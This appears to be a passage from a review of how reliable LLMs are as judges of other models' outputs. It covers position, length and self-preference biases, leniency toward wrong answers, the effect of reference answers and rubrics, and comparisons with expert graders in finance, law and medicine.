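A bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for longer texts, can change many more verdicts when two texts are close in quality. Suppose that the judge in the pairwise model adds 1 point to whichever text is longer. If the longer text is worse by 0.5 points, the bias raises its chance of being preferred from 36 to 64 percent. If it is worse by 3 points, the bias raises that chance only from 2 to 8 percent.

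In tests, swapping the order of two texts changed LLM judges' verdicts more often when the texts were closer in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5 percent of the time when it compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, two chatbots of similar ability, and 98.8 percent of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The six judges tested by Brocai and Becker were also more consistent when the quality gap between two individual texts was larger.

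The preferred position varies by judge and task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the answer shown first won most of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, a result that chance could explain. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on a pair of reading passages differed between the two orders, it chose the text shown first both times in 97 percent of cases. On essays, it did so in 3 percent. Running every comparison in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the advantage of position but leaves many close pairs undecided.

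LLM judges can also favor longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and lengthened each by adding a reworded copy of the list, which gave no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9 percent.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 12 biases of this kind. It tests for them by changing a feature that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues refine this method by counting only verdicts that were correct before the change. To test for length bias, for example, they had one LLM shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, and a second LLM check that the better answer was still better. The table shows the share of correct verdicts that became wrong for five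 of their 18 judges. The last two columns count changes in both directions over all 12 biases they tested.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 41% | 53% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 22% | 46% | 766 | 303 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 9% | 476 | 273 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 8% | 444 | 222 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 10% | 384 | 291 |

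The stronger judges were less biased, and the last two columns suggest that their remaining bias is smaller than the percentages imply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed in both directions, so its accuracy over all 4,504 comparisons fell by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many of its changes may have been random reversals on close pairs. Shortening a good answer can also make it worse, which would narrow the quality gap even if it remained the better answer. Zhou and colleagues did not separate their results by the size of this gap, so the results don't show whether length influences verdicts more on close pairs, as the model predicts.

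A third possible influence is familiar style. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 favored its own by about 25 percent, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to prove that judges prefer their own writing, since a judge's answers may actually be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tests judges on answers meant to be equal in quality, so that any consistent preference must come from something other than quality. But equal quality is hard to establish. On deliberately borderline cases, three experts agreed with the automatic decision about whether two answers were equal only 80 percent of the time.

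Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, studied familiarity more directly, using perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to an LLM:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

The LLM gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and $n$ is the number of words. (LLMs actually work with pieces of words.) Perplexity is low when these probabilities are generally high. Murugadoss and colleagues compared perplexity with scores that LLMs gave when prompted, on eight datasets with human ratings. For qualities related to how a text is written, perplexity had an average correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for the prompted scores, even though measuring perplexity doesn't involve asking the LLM for a judgment.

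The advantage held for only some qualities. The next table gives average correlations with human ratings. The prompted scores come from three prompts with increasingly detailed instructions.

| Quality | Perplexity | Prompted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45 to 0.47 |

On a set of reasoning problems, perplexity also had a much lower correlation than prompted scores, at 0.16 compared with 0.29 to 0.39. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo gave the highest overall correlation, 0.47, but Murugadoss and colleagues report no perplexity results for that model.

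Predictable text is often more fluent, so a judge that favors it will often be right when only one text is clumsy. When both texts are fluent summaries, the judge could choose the more conventionally worded one over the more accurate one. Murugadoss and colleagues did not test pairs of similar quality, so we don't know how often this happens.

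## Recognizing poor outputs

Shen and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with the experts most on some of the weakest summarization systems, but several later studies found that LLM judges accept much of the work that people reject. The later studies mostly measure acceptance decisions rather than rankings, using two rates. The true positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it rejects. A lenient judge has a high true positive rate and a low true negative rate.

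### Feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 LLMs comment on 366 faulty Python programs written by high school students. For example, a student who wants to swap two variables might write `x, y = x, y`, which changes nothing. A valid comment would suggest `x, y = y, x`. The same 14 LLMs then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labeled about 6,000 comments by six of the LLMs and found 453 of them, about 7.5 percent, invalid. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

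Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5 percent, but also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8 percent. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge.

The judges had the assignment, the student's program, the test results and a corrected program. The LLM whose comments they were judging had written the corrected program, and the judges had no independently checked solution. The prompt included a warning that some comments might be invalid, but it also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, which may have made the judges more likely to accept them. The newest judges date from the first half of 2025, so current models may do better.

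### Why overall agreement hides missed errors

Suppose a judge accepts 96 percent of good outputs and rejects 25 percent of bad ones. The table shows how it would do on two batches of 100 outputs.

| | 90 good, 10 bad | 50 good, 50 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 86.4 | 48 |
| Good outputs rejected | 3.6 | 2 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 2.5 | 12.5 |
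| Raw agreement with people | 88.9% | 60.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 41% | 86% |
| Share of all outputs accepted | 93.9% | 85.5% |

The judge accepts the same share of good outputs in both batches, and wrongly accepts the same large share of bad ones. Its agreement on the first batch is high, at 88.9 percent, but a program that accepted everything would reach 90 percent. Kappa is low for both batches. The last row shows that leniency makes weak systems look better than they are. The second batch has 40 fewer good outputs, but the judge accepts only 8.4 fewer outputs overall.

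When bad outputs are very rare, even a lenient judge produces mostly false alarms. If one output in 1,000 were bad, only 0.6 percent of this judge's rejections would be correct. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports the same figure from practice, though the underlying rates may have been different. Russell's team monitors the AI tools that MagicSchool, an education company, provides to teachers and students. The team began to flag an output only if it failed every one of several repeated judge runs. It also chose a suitable judge model for each check and softened the grading criteria. After these changes, the share of correct flags rose from 0.6 to 49 percent, and the judges still caught every case in a test set of synthetic, deliberately severe failures. That test doesn't show how many subtle failures the judges missed.

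### Vetoes and statistical corrections

To catch more errors, Jain and colleagues let a minority of judges reject a comment. They tested how closely each method could estimate the share of an LLM's comments that were valid. The worst estimate by a single judge was 17.6 percentage points too low (75.2 percent instead of 92.8), so not every error came from leniency. A majority vote of the 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because 9.7 percent of the verdicts were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired many of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

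The minority veto counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, although Jain and colleagues chose the number four using the same human labels. The veto's true negative rate was still only 30.9 percent, compared with 19.2 percent for the majority vote. Its estimates were close mainly because wrongly accepted comments offset wrongly rejected ones. In a typical set of 1,000 comments, the veto would accept about 52 invalid ones and reject about 42 valid ones, so its estimate would be only 1 point too high. But only about 36 percent of its rejections would be correct. The veto is therefore much better for estimating an LLM's overall quality than for finding its bad comments.

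Jain and colleagues also tried to correct for leniency directly. If a share $g$ of an LLM's outputs is valid, and a judge has true positive rate $t$ and true negative rate $s$, the share that the judge accepts is

$$P=gt+(1-g)(1-s)$$

The first term is the valid outputs that the judge accepts, and the second is the invalid ones it lets through. Someone who knows both rates can solve for $g$:

$$g=\frac{P-(1-s)}{t+s-1}$$

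For the batch with 90 good outputs, this gives (0.939 − 0.75)/0.21, or 0.90, which is correct. But dividing by 0.21 magnifies any error in $P$ almost fivefold. If the judge accepted one more output in the batch, the estimate would rise by nearly 5 percentage points.

To get steadier estimates, Jain and colleagues fitted the equation to all the judges and LLMs at once. They used 196 acceptance shares, one for each combination of judge and LLM, to estimate 42 unknowns, which were the quality of 14 LLMs and two rates for each of 14 judges. They penalized the fit for departing from the values from the human labels, most heavily for the true negative rates. Without human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one LLM's comments, it was about the same as the veto's 2.8 points, and with labels for five, it was 1.2. These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because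 labeling five of the six LLMs leaves only one to test, so the 1.2 is an average of single errors, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six.

The correction assumes that a judge's rates are the same for every LLM it grades. A better LLM may make fewer but subtler mistakes, which the judge would miss more often. The judge's true negative rate would then be lower for that LLM, and the correction would overestimate the LLM's quality. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the rates could vary with the type of error or the LLM that made it.

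### Finding rare bad summaries

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses SummEval, the same dataset Shen and colleagues used, so its results offer a more direct comparison. It counts a summary as unacceptable on a dimension if the three experts, all developers of summarization systems, rated it 1 to 3 out of 5. The table compares GPT-4 and the crowd workers with the experts.

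| Dimension | Unacceptable to experts | GPT-4, true positive rate | GPT-4, true negative rate | GPT-4, rejections that are right | Crowd workers, true negative rate | Crowd workers, rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 91% | 48% | 79% | 22% | 46% |
| Consistency | 10% | 96% | 71% | 65% | 17% | 8% |
| Fluency | 7% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 30% | 9% |
| Relevance | 21% | 76% | 69% | 44% | 17% | 24% |

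GPT-4 missed more than half of the incoherent summaries, so a developer who read only its rejections would underestimate how common they were. It did best on consistency, where it caught 71 percent of the unacceptable summaries. The crowd workers did much worse, and their rejections were right about as often as random ones.

Much of the variation in the share of rejections that are right comes from differences in how rare bad summaries are. GPT-4's true positive and true negative rates are similar for coherence and fluency, but 79 percent of its coherence rejections are right, compared with 52 percent for fluency. If 41 percent of summaries were unacceptable on fluency, as they are on coherence, about 91 percent of its fluency rejections would be right.

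Some judges were stricter than the experts. The experts found 41 percent of summaries unacceptable on coherence, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 73 percent and Mixtral-8x7B rejected 85 percent. Claude Sonnet was more lenient than the experts on fluency, rejecting 2 percent of summaries compared with their 7 percent.

Verga and colleagues found that a panel of cheaper models could grade short factual answers better than GPT-4 alone. Li, Wu and colleagues later tested whether panels also work for summaries, averaging the scores of three judges in each panel. The strong panel combined GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and Claude Sonnet, and the weaker panel combined GPT-3.5 Turbo, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral-8x7B. The table gives F1 scores for unacceptable summaries, where higher is better.

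| Dimension | Best strong judge | Strong panel | Best weaker judge | Weaker panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The strong panel slightly outperformed its best member on every dimension, while the weaker panel gained almost nothing. The choice of judges mattered far more than having three of them. Adding judges beyond the third brought little further improvement.

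Some of the judgments counted as mistakes were correct. One summary said that the cyclist Bradley Wiggins had won seven medals at the 2016 Olympics, although the article was about his plans before those games. All three experts gave the summary 5 for consistency, while the three strong judges gave it 2 or 3 and pointed out the error. When human raters miss an error like this, a judge that catches it gets a lower true positive rate.

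### Leniency and reference answers

An LLM judge can check an answer much more easily if it has the correct one. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) gave judges reference answers to 400 trivia questions and had them mark the answers of nine LLMs as correct or incorrect. People rarely disagreed about these answers, so inconsistency in the human ratings explains little of the judges' error.

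Thakur and colleagues estimated leniency with a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise, it accepts the answer with probability $P_+$, whether or not the answer is correct. The two rates are then

$$\text{true positive rate}=P_c+(1-P_c)P_+$$

$$\text{true negative rate}=P_c+(1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

The last two columns below come from putting their estimates into these formulas.

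| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 91% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 74% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 99% | 66% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 94% |

All of these judges except JudgeLM lean toward accepting answers, but they still reject most wrong ones. A judge that accepts 96 percent of correct outputs and rejects 25 percent of incorrect ones, like those in the programming study, would have a $P_+$ of 0.95 and a $P_c$ of only 0.21. Its $P_+$ is close to that of Llama-3 70B, so the two differ mainly in how often they can tell whether an output is right. Leniency does a great deal of harm unless the judge has a reference answer to check against.

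Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested LLM judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they weren't given a reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings. On a subset of answers that people had also labeled, the new verdicts generally matched the human labels.

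References can also do harm when many different texts are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference raised balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one acceptable answer. But on summaries, a judge given both the article and a reference summary wrongly flagged 70 percent of correct sentences, compared with 31 percent when given only the article. The judge apparently treated differences from the reference as errors, much as ROUGE does.

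### Visible and hidden errors

These studies cover quite different kinds of bad output. The table also includes *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 4,530 answers about solar cells and computed the correct answers from a database instead of using human ratings.

| Study | What counts as bad | What the judge can check against | True negative rate |
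|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | A wrong name in a trivia answer | Reference answer | 98% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Thakur and colleagues | An incomplete trivia answer | Reference answer | 34% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Li, Wu and colleagues | A summary that experts rate 1 to 3 | The article | 43% to 71% (GPT-4) |
| Jain and colleagues | Wrong advice about a program | The program and its test results | Under 25% (most judges) |
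| Han, Zhou and Yuan | A wrong figure or list about solar cells | Reference answer | 99.9% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Han, Zhou and Yuan | The same | Nothing | 89% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Han, Zhou and Yuan | The same, in answers from database queries | Nothing | 53% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

A judge can spot a repeated sentence or a garbled name just by reading the text. But it has to work out what a program does to recognize wrong advice about it, and it needs the data to recognize a wrong median. A judge that can't make these checks, perhaps because it couldn't have answered the question itself, has to rely on how plausible the text sounds. Plausibility is less reliable when the text comes from a fluent system, because its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

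In the solar cell study, how well Claude Opus 5.5 recognized wrong answers depended on which system produced them and what information the judge had. Without a reference answer, it accepted only 6 to 11 percent of wrong answers from systems that searched the text of papers, but 47 percent from the system that queried a database. The latter figure fell to 26 percent when the judge could also see the queries and their results, which let it spot mistakes such as calculating an average instead of a median. With the reference answer, it accepted under 1 percent. Without a reference, it also rejected 31 percent of all correct answers.

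Omissions are another kind of hidden error. In the trivia study, both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught nearly all wrong names but only a quarter to a third of incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". Li, Wu and colleagues describe a summary of an article which reported that babies who took antibiotics were more likely to become overweight. The summary described the researchers' data and gave the share of children who were overweight, but left out the link to antibiotics. All three experts gave it 3 for relevance, while Claude Sonnet gave it 5 and praised it for reporting the link. The judge had the article in its prompt and seems to have credited the summary with a finding that appears only in the article.

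### Ranking well but accepting too much

The hypothetical judge of summaries A to F ranked the three bad summaries correctly but accepted two of them because its scores were too high relative to the pass mark. A judge that accepts 96 percent of good outputs but rejects only 25 percent of bad ones may also be giving scores that are too high for its pass mark.

Suppose a judge's scores for good outputs and for bad outputs each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge accepts 96 percent of good outputs and rejects 25 percent of bad ones, then good outputs score 1.08 points higher than bad ones on average, and the pass mark is 0.67 points below the average bad output. This judge would score a good output above a bad one 78 percent of the time. With a pass mark halfway between the two averages, it would accept about 70 percent of good outputs and reject about 70 percent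 of bad ones. It would then reject seven of the ten bad outputs in the first batch above, but also about 27 of the 90 good ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate in the programming study, and the same calculation gives it a separation of 1.07 points between valid and invalid comments. It was stricter than a judge with rates of 96 and 25 percent, but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. GPT-4's rates for consistency on SummEval give a much larger separation, 2.3 points.

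Both the prompt and the model can change how lenient a judge is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 60 combinations of prompts, scales and models were all between 92.7 and 98.3 percent accurate, but the leniency rate fell from 81 percent with a basic prompt to 52 percent with a long, detailed one. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, the rate ranged from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 100 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

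LLM judges can also differ widely in how strictly they score essays while agreeing with human rankings to a similar degree. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the judges' average strictness differed by as much as 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, yet their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. On essays from Brazil's national exam, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern comes from grouping the essays by noisy human scores. In a check on other essays that used one rater to group them and another to test the judges, the effect remained but varied between sets of essays.

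The mix of good and bad outputs can also make the same judge appear to get both better and worse as quality rises. Suppose the earlier judge, which recognizes 96 percent of good outputs and 25 percent of bad ones, rates a system that improves from 50 to 99 percent good outputs. Its raw agreement with people rises from 60.5 to 95.3 percent, while the Pearson correlation between its verdicts and the human ones falls from 0.30 to 0.10. Someone who looks at correlations, as Shen and colleagues did, will conclude that the judge does worse on better systems, even though its true negative rate is 25 percent at every level of quality.

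A judge's leniency doesn't change how it ranks systems if it is similarly lenient toward all of them. In the trivia study, Mistral 7B's verdicts matched human verdicts far less closely than GPT-4 Turbo's, but its ranking of the nine LLMs had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Most of the judges in that study ranked the better LLMs well and had more trouble with the weaker ones. Shen and colleagues found the reverse within summarization systems.

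A judge that is more lenient toward some systems than others can even rank them in the wrong order. In the solar cell study, the worst of the six systems answered without looking anything up and was right only 4 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small judge working without reference answers, accepted 91 percent of that system's wrong answers and ranked it first.

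## Judging professional and expert-level work

An LLM judge is likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Suppose an accounting question is about how a two-year telephone lease that began in April affects a company's 2023 accounts. The lease costs $21,000 in total, and the company pays $3,000 of that in 2023. Under the simplified rules for small leases, the company spreads the cost evenly, so its expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A fluent answer might report the $3,000 paid, and a judge that would have made the same mistake will probably accept it.

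This competence limit matters more as systems improve, because the remaining mistakes are ones that capable models still make, and more of the correct answers are beyond what the judge could have produced. Ordinary human ratings may not reveal the problem, because people can miss the same mistakes. *JudgeBench*, a set of difficult answer pairs for testing judges, therefore labels answers by objective correctness instead of crowd workers' preferences.

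### The competence limit

Suppose a judge solves each question itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. The judge solves a share $c$ of the questions and the system solves a share $g$. When both are wrong, their answers match with probability $m$. If their successes are independent, the share of correct verdicts is

$$\text{accuracy}=c+(1-c)(1-g)(1-m)$$

The judge's verdict is right if its own answer is right, or if it and the system give different wrong answers. Suppose the judge answers 70 percent of questions correctly ($c$ = 0.7) and two wrong answers match 20 percent of the time ($m$ = 0.2). Its verdicts are then 82 percent accurate for a system that solves half the questions and 72 percent accurate for one that solves 90 percent. The judge is equally competent in both cases, but the better system correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge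 rejects those answers. Accepting every answer from the better system would give 90 percent accuracy.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether real judges have this problem. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, including the one about the telephone lease, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six LLMs answered all 200 questions, and three people labeled each of the 1,200 responses, counting a response as wrong if any part was wrong. Five of the LLMs then acted as judges. Because these judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare each judge's verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with its verdicts on questions it had gotten wrong.

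The table shows Cohen's kappa with the human labels when the judges graded one response at a time. It leaves out the 14 percent of responses for which the human labels were inconclusive.

| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
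| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, every judge agreed with people less on questions it had answered wrongly. These questions are probably harder for the other LLMs too, which changes the mix of right and wrong responses, and that alone can lower kappa. But an expert reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same responses with the same labels, so the main problem was that GPT-4o lacked the right answer. Judges were also more likely to accept a wrong response if it was their own, which may explain some of the gap.

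The kappas on questions the judges had answered wrongly are slightly positive. A judge that only compared each response with its own wrong answer would reject every correct response, which would usually make kappa negative. These judges could therefore recognize some correct answers that they had failed to produce.

A reference helps only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with an expert's reference, and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answer, which people had checked. Checking a model's answer may therefore be nearly as useful as writing one from scratch. With a reference that people had edited to make it wrong, kappa was 0.21. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers they took from MT-Bench were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

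The responses in this study were not expert-level. On the finance questions, accuracy ranged from 35 percent for the weakest LLM to 68 percent for GPT-4o. Newer judges can answer more such questions, but they also grade stronger systems. Even Claude Opus 5.5 missed many wrong answers about solar cells when it had no reference answer.

It is less clear whether the LLM that answers questions best is also the best judge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between the two abilities and another that found that being better at one doesn't always mean being better at the other. Both compared LLMs over whole datasets, so neither contradicts the finding that a given judge does worse on questions it can't answer.

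### Work that rivals an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested a grader on work that was often close to expert quality. OpenAI collected tasks such as drafting a legal document or preparing a sales forecast from professionals in 44 occupations. The 220 tasks used for grading would take a professional an average of more than nine hours each. Experts in each occupation compared AI work with a human professional's in blind tests. They judged work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best system, to be as good or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons.

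The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. It agreed with an expert 65.7 percent of the time, while two experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time. (Choosing opposite sides counts as no agreement, and a tie against a preference counts as half.)

The difference of five percentage points may understate how much worse the grader was. Suppose there are no ties, each piece of work is equally likely to be the better one, and all comparisons are equally hard. Two experts who agree 70.8 percent of the time would then each be right 82 percent of the time, and the grader 74 percent.

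Agreement was highest on work by weaker models, both between experts and between the grader and experts. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that this work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Raters would also agree more often by chance on weaker models. If they each choose the professional's work 90 percent of the time, they would agree by chance 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their choices are evenly split. The lower agreement on strong models therefore doesn't prove that the grader was worse at judging good work.

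The grader agreed with experts less well on responses from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favor their own responses. They recommend expert comparison as the main method and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

### Grading with a rubric

A grader asked which of two reports is better has to decide what matters. A rubric lists specific requirements, which the grader usually marks as met or not met. For the telephone lease, it might require an expense of $7,875. A rubric can therefore supply some of the knowledge a judge lacks.

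Several studies compare LLM judges with experts at grading professional work. In *PRBench* (2025), both graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 legal and financial tasks. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three LLM judges with financial analysts who have about ten years' experience. *ICBCBench* (2026) covers long financial reports, and *FinTrace* (2026) covers AI agents that use tools for financial tasks. *MKA* (2026) tests agents on professional tasks with objective requirements, such as correct calculations and formatting.

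| Study | How people and judges graded | Statistic | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Overall preference | Agreement, half credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *PRBench* | Rubric items | Cohen's kappa | 0.60 (o4-mini) | 0.59 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Rubric items | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| *ICBCBench* | Scores based on a rubric | Spearman | 0.64 | 0.64 |
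| *FinTrace* | Scores for the final answer | Weighted kappa | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| *MKA* | Rubric items | Raw agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |

On most of the legal and financial work, judges agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with one another, or better. A judge that knows less than the experts and misses things they notice can still do this if it makes fewer random errors. In *ICBCBench*, two experts' scores for the same report differed by an average of 15.4 points, while two LLMs' scores differed by only 5.8. But the correlation between the LLMs' rankings was 0.66, barely higher than the experts' 0.64, so the LLMs' scores were closer mostly because they used the scale in similar ways.

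Part of the judge's lead in *FinTrace* comes from comparing the judge with the average of two people's scores. If we treat the kappas as correlations, we would expect another human rater to reach about 0.64 against that average, which would cut the judge's lead roughly in half.

In *MKA*, two experts disagreed on 0.2 percent of the criteria, while the judge and an expert disagreed on 3.8 percent, so human disagreement can't explain the judge's errors. The work was of mixed quality, and experts marked 65.8 percent of the criteria as met.

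People may accept an LLM judge's grade that they would not have given themselves. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders scored answers to business cases before reviewing an LLM judge's grades. They considered 96 percent of its grades acceptable or mainly acceptable, but its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.54. The human graders agreed with one another about as much.

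### Do rubrics raise agreement?

In *FrontierFinance* (2026), giving an LLM judge a rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63. Someone without financial expertise wrote the prompt used to get quality scores, so a better prompt might have narrowed the difference. Even with the rubric, the judge fell short of the study's human graders, whose grades had a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert's.

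In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), LLM judges agreed with lawyers better when they graded individual legal issues than when they gave one overall score, although the overall-score prompt also included the rubric and the court's decision. Dividing the work into smaller judgments therefore seems to help, apart from any benefit of the information in the rubric.

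Even with a rubric, agreement depends on the judge's competence. Using the same itemized rubrics, GPT and Gemini models agreed with lawyers at Krippendorff's alphas of 0.62 to 0.74, while the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached only 0.20. The LLM judges were also less strict than the lawyers because they confused similar legal concepts.

A much larger failure occurred in a study of the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs write a legal judgment under exam conditions. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the judgments, and GPT-4o had the grading criteria and a correct legal analysis.

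| Answer written by | Committee's total, out of 100 | GPT-4o's total, out of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three answers failed badly. They misapplied the law, and some cited provisions that don't exist. GPT-4o still gave them nearly full marks for their use of legal provisions. The answers by GPT-4.1 and Claude were well written, and at first even the committee thought they looked legally valid. The study covered only three answers, all of them poor, so it is evidence of leniency toward polished bad work but doesn't show whether LLM judges also misjudge good work.

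Having the correct analysis may have helped GPT-4o less than references helped the judges in the finance study because a legal judgment has no single figure to check. For example, Claude's decision was largely correct but its reasoning was badly flawed, which a judge has to follow the legal argument to notice.

It is still uncertain whether rubrics help LLM judges assess the best work. In *PRBench*, a judge using a rubric matched the experts on answers by leading models, which is encouraging. The GPT-5 grader fell short of experts when it chose between pieces of strong work by overall preference. But the two studies used different tasks, judges and statistics, so the rubric may not explain the difference. No published study appears to have tested this directly by having experts and judges grade the same excellent and poor outputs with and without a rubric.

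Rubrics could hide differences between the best reports, because two reports that meet every requirement get the same score even if experts clearly prefer one. *FinResearchBench II* also favors a smaller set of criteria that judges apply consistently over a larger, noisier one. This makes grading more reliable, but the discarded criteria may include some that distinguish excellent work from competent work.

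### Medical answers

HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations, allows a large-scale comparison of LLM judges with physicians. Physicians marked whether chatbot answers met criteria such as asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these labels. The answers were mostly acceptable, as 77 percent of the labels were "met". When physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5 percent of the time. With this mix of labels, they would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance, so their kappa was only about 0.36.

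HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" labels. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, which agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Newer graders have not clearly improved on this, and whether they appear better or worse than physicians depends on the sample. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the freely downloadable Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports 0.667 to 0.674 for LLM graders on 52 of the original English cases, compared with 0.728 for physicians.

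Physicians disagree so much that HealthBench is a poor test of whether a judge is better than a typical physician. Questions with clearer and fuller context could reduce this disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but in only 13 percent when the medical evidence itself was uncertain or when there was no uncertainty.

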